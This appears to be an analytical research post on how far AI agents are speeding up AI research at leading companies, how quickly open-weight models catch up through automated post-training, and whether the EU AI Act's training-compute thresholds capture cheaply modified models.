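After a rise from 1% to 26%, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, not 26 times, if those tasks had taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, while all other work went on as before. The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller because people still have to supervise it and experiments still take time. The index also depends on Claude's judgement of its own work.

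Anthropic has estimated a much smaller speed-up in its overall pace. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times in the later system card for a Haiku model. Both figures are below a doubling, even though Claude's share of the work had grown so much.

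OpenAI's main figure is that the share of research compute used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and OpenAI hasn't said how large it became. A later OpenAI chart, which Willison (2026) describes, shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, $600 buys four hours of work.

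These figures measure what goes into research. They suggest that OpenAI's researchers find agents valuable, but researchers could spend ten times as much on agents and make only slightly faster progress. Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. This matters especially in post-training, where the experiments can be small. In the PostTrainBench tests, running Claude Opus 4.6 cost almost as much as the processors that trained the models. A company that made its experiments much cheaper might find that agents had become its largest expense.

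Some measures are closer to output but hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this would make researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the assumptions. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that its survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

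### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most informative figures since October. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and they saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

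*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The conclusions are also hard for outsiders to check. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to avoid speeding up other developers. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

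An extra supply of compute for experiments may explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

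labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is less than half.

The formula also makes it possible to compare employees' productivity estimates with benchmark results. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. With the same research compute, 12 times as much labour would make software progress about 3.9 times as fast, roughly twice the acceleration that METR measured. The employees may be overestimating the benefit, or the model may be too new to have had its full effect on benchmark scores. The comparison is rough because these scores also reflect growth in training compute.

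By the same formula, a fivefold speed-up of post-training research with fixed compute would require agents to multiply labour by about 19. If experiments needed so little compute that labour's exponent was 0.7 instead of 0.55, a tenfold increase would be enough. This would make the fivefold speed-up much easier to achieve, but it wouldn't change how much that speed-up would accelerate AI progress as a whole.

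METR's benchmark result, which comes from Anthropic's own capability index, doesn't show that agents have sped up post-training more than pretraining. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that this index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. Post-training makes models better at these tasks, so faster post-training research could produce an acceleration on the index, but so could better base models or more compute for reinforcement learning. None of the published figures separates pretraining from post-training. Anthropic has already sorted its research into 378 categories, so it could provide a first comparison by publishing its automation index separately for pretraining and post-training tasks.

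## How fast reasoning ability would spread to other developers

Developers outside the leading companies can use post-training agents too. A company that has never trained a language model might want one that reasons well about its own kind of problem. It could download an open model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and have an agent post-train it. Without the agent, the company would have to hire specialists, and even OpenAI's specialists might have needed an extra two weeks to adapt an existing recipe to GPT-5.6 Luna.

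The agent replaces skill and saves time, but the company still needs someone else to release a good base model, and it has to pay for long reinforcement learning runs and find tasks that a program can check.

### Whether open models can do the post-training

The owner of a closed model can refuse to sell access to it, so reasoning ability would spread more reliably if open models could do the post-training themselves. In March 2026, open models were clearly behind closed ones at this. GLM-5, the best open model that Rank and colleagues tested as an agent, scored 13.9% on PostTrainBench and Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3%, compared with 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The open models ran in the OpenCode scaffold, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max also did badly. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% in OpenCode, so the scaffold explains only part of the gap.

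By August, an open model had caught up with Opus 4.6. In the study that found that agents rarely change strategy, Lim and colleagues also compared three agents that each trained Qwen3-1.7B for three tests. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Agent's model | School mathematics | Python functions | Competition mathematics | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.7 | 32.0 | 3.3 | 48.6% |
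| GLM-5.2 (open) | 49.5 | 44.5 | 3.3 | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.4 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 23.5% |
| Developer's assistant version | 88.7 | 66.5 | 33.3 | 100% |

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both ran in Claude Code, so this comparison is fairer than the one in March. But it is also much smaller, with only one base model, and the standard deviations on the first two tests are 7 to 10 points. GLM-5.2 came out in June, four months after Opus 4.6, and by August some closed agents were better. On the full PostTrainBench, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2%. Open models therefore seem to lag by months as post-training agents, much as they do in other work.

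Open agents are also cheap. Rank and colleagues paid about $170 to run GLM-5 through a full set of 28 sessions, or about $6 a session. That was roughly a quarter of what Opus 4.6 cost, and much less than the cost of the processor. A developer can rent both the model and the processor by the hour, or use an online fine-tuning service that supplies the processors. But very small agents don't seem good enough yet. *AutoTrainess* reports poor results from an agent that used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, even though the paper's tools had helped larger models.

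### What the developer still needs

Agents at other developers can post-train a base model only if it has been released, and companies change their minds about releasing them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving towards closed models. If the main open developers stopped publishing their models, agents elsewhere could only keep improving old ones, and the gains from a fixed base model may run out.

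Compute is a smaller obstacle for a company than for a university. The 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero would cost about $300,000 at $3 an hour, and experiments would add to that cost. A developer copying a known recipe needs fewer experiments but still needs some. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can learn from what others have published.

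Good tasks with reliable checks may be harder to get. Lambert expects open models to stay close behind in coding because public code is plentiful and developers can find clever ways to verify results. In other fields, the leading companies can learn from paying customers what their models get wrong. An agent can write a program that checks a sum, but it can't easily find out what an experienced insurance lawyer would consider a good answer.

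Developers can avoid some of this work through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI gives the results below, in percent.

| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
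| Qwen2.5 after distillation | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 after distillation | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 after distillation | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but all the distilled models lost more on GPQA's science questions, which depend more on knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. It thinks distillation could cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but doubts that this would make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It also agrees with Lambert that reasoning well in many settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. The leading companies could also keep their strongest models to themselves or limit them to selected customers, which would leave followers with weaker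 models to distill from.

### How far behind open models are

Reasoning ability spread quickly even before agents could do post-training. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched several of its benchmark results with R1 about four months later. DeepSeek already had a base model, V3, so it didn't have to pretrain a new one after seeing what OpenAI had achieved.

Open models still trail the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's figures for January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5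 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The same gap can therefore be measured as four, six or eight months, depending on the comparison. In April, for example, the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

Other general indexes can give shorter estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. However, GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

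The lag is longer on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Its authors suspect that open developers train towards the public tests, intentionally or not. Part of the difference may also arise because testers who want to protect a private benchmark often run open models through outside companies, which sometimes set them up badly. The authors still think the lag in real work is probably even longer than on private benchmarks.

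In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole computer networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open models will match the large jumps that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly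 less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Later figures don't show a shorter lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October on a cybersecurity index, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model. These tests differ from the earlier ones, so the higher figures don't prove that the lag has grown either.

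### Two predictions about the lag

One prediction is that reasoning ability will spread faster because agents will automate the work of finding the training recipe. How much time this saves a developer trying to catch up depends on what else it has to do. Suppose it takes two months to work out how to reproduce the leader's advance, three months to pretrain a new base model and half a month to post-train it. If agents do the first step ten times as fast, the total falls from 5.5 months to 3.7. If the developer already has a suitable base model, the total falls from 2.5 months to 0.7. On this view, the lag should shrink most in mathematics and programming, where an agent can use a score to check whether it has succeeded, and soon after a strong open base model appears.

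The opposite prediction is that the leaders will pull away because they have the best agents and the most compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. A company in this position can run more copies of a better agent and more of the experiments that the agents propose. Epoch AI thinks the effect on research is still small but will probably grow within a few years, and could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stays the same. The leaders can also copy open developers' published methods, so cheaper copying benefits them too.

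A lag measured in months can be misleading when the pace of progress changes. Suppose leaders and followers both improve by one point a month, and the followers are six points behind, which is a lag of six months. The table shows what happens a year after a change of pace.

| Change of pace | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 6 | 6 |
| Both become twice as fast | 6 | 3 |
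| Only the leaders become twice as fast | 18 | 9 |

If everybody speeds up equally, the lag halves but the gap in ability stays the same. If only the leaders speed up, the gap triples while the lag grows by only half. The first prediction therefore holds only if the gap in points shrinks as well as the lag.

So far the evidence doesn't clearly favour either prediction. In *How far behind are open models*, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The small lag at that time fits the idea that post-training advances spread quickly, since the leaders' new advantage was then a post-training method. The growth since then means that better post-training agents haven't yet visibly reduced the lag. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026, while AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity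 had shrunk. Most of these measurements cover models made before agents were much good at post-training, and none separates the effect of post-training from that of better base models.

Both predictions could also come true, because the strongest closed models might move further ahead while many more companies reach the level that only the leaders had a year earlier. Open models seem to have become more useful even though the lag hasn't clearly changed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

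### Rules based on training compute

If companies can make an existing model much more capable with little compute, rules that depend on training compute may miss the change. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) also cover companies that modify somebody else's model.

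Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company then has to document only its changes and the new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission still judges each case individually.

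Few companies are likely to reach the threshold with a large model. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for three open models. It assumes that an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and costs $3 an hour.

| Original model | Training compute (operations) | One third | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 127,000 | $0.4 million |
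| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^23 | 579,000 | $1.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2.2 million | $6.7 million |

With V4-Pro, a company could use more than 20 times as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and stay below the threshold. In practice it could use even more, because processors perform fewer useful operations per hour when generating answers than when training. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that, in the guidelines, the Commission itself expects few current modifications to qualify.

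DeepSeek's models show that additional training below the one-third threshold can improve a model considerably. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and that building the May 2025 version of R1 on it brought the total to 4.0 × 10^24. With about a fifth more compute, the score on Epoch AI's index rose from 133 to 142, slightly more than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Another company doing the same work would not have become a provider under the one-third rule.

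The rule also treats the same training differently depending on who does it. The law firm Orrick writes in *EU Commission* (2025) that any further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model, and that the one-third test applies only to other companies. If Epoch AI's estimate for V4-Pro is right, DeepSeek could take the model past 10^25 operations by adding just over 3% to its training compute. An outside company that did the same training would be far below the one-third threshold.

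One reply is that compute still indicates how capable the base model is, and the base model loosely limits what post-training can achieve. Few developers can afford to pretrain a very capable model, so a rule that covers them applies to the source of most of the ability without burdening thousands of companies that make small changes. The threshold would also cover a company that did ten times as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero on the same base model, since that would take just over a third of the pretraining compute.

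This reply is stronger when applied to models from the same year than to a fixed threshold. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scores 148 but took 5.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. As methods improve, a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable base model, and post-training makes it more capable still.

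The Act also requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology makes this necessary, and allows it to classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, whatever its training compute. But the Commission would first have to learn that a modified model had become that capable, and automated post-training could cheaply produce many modified models to test.
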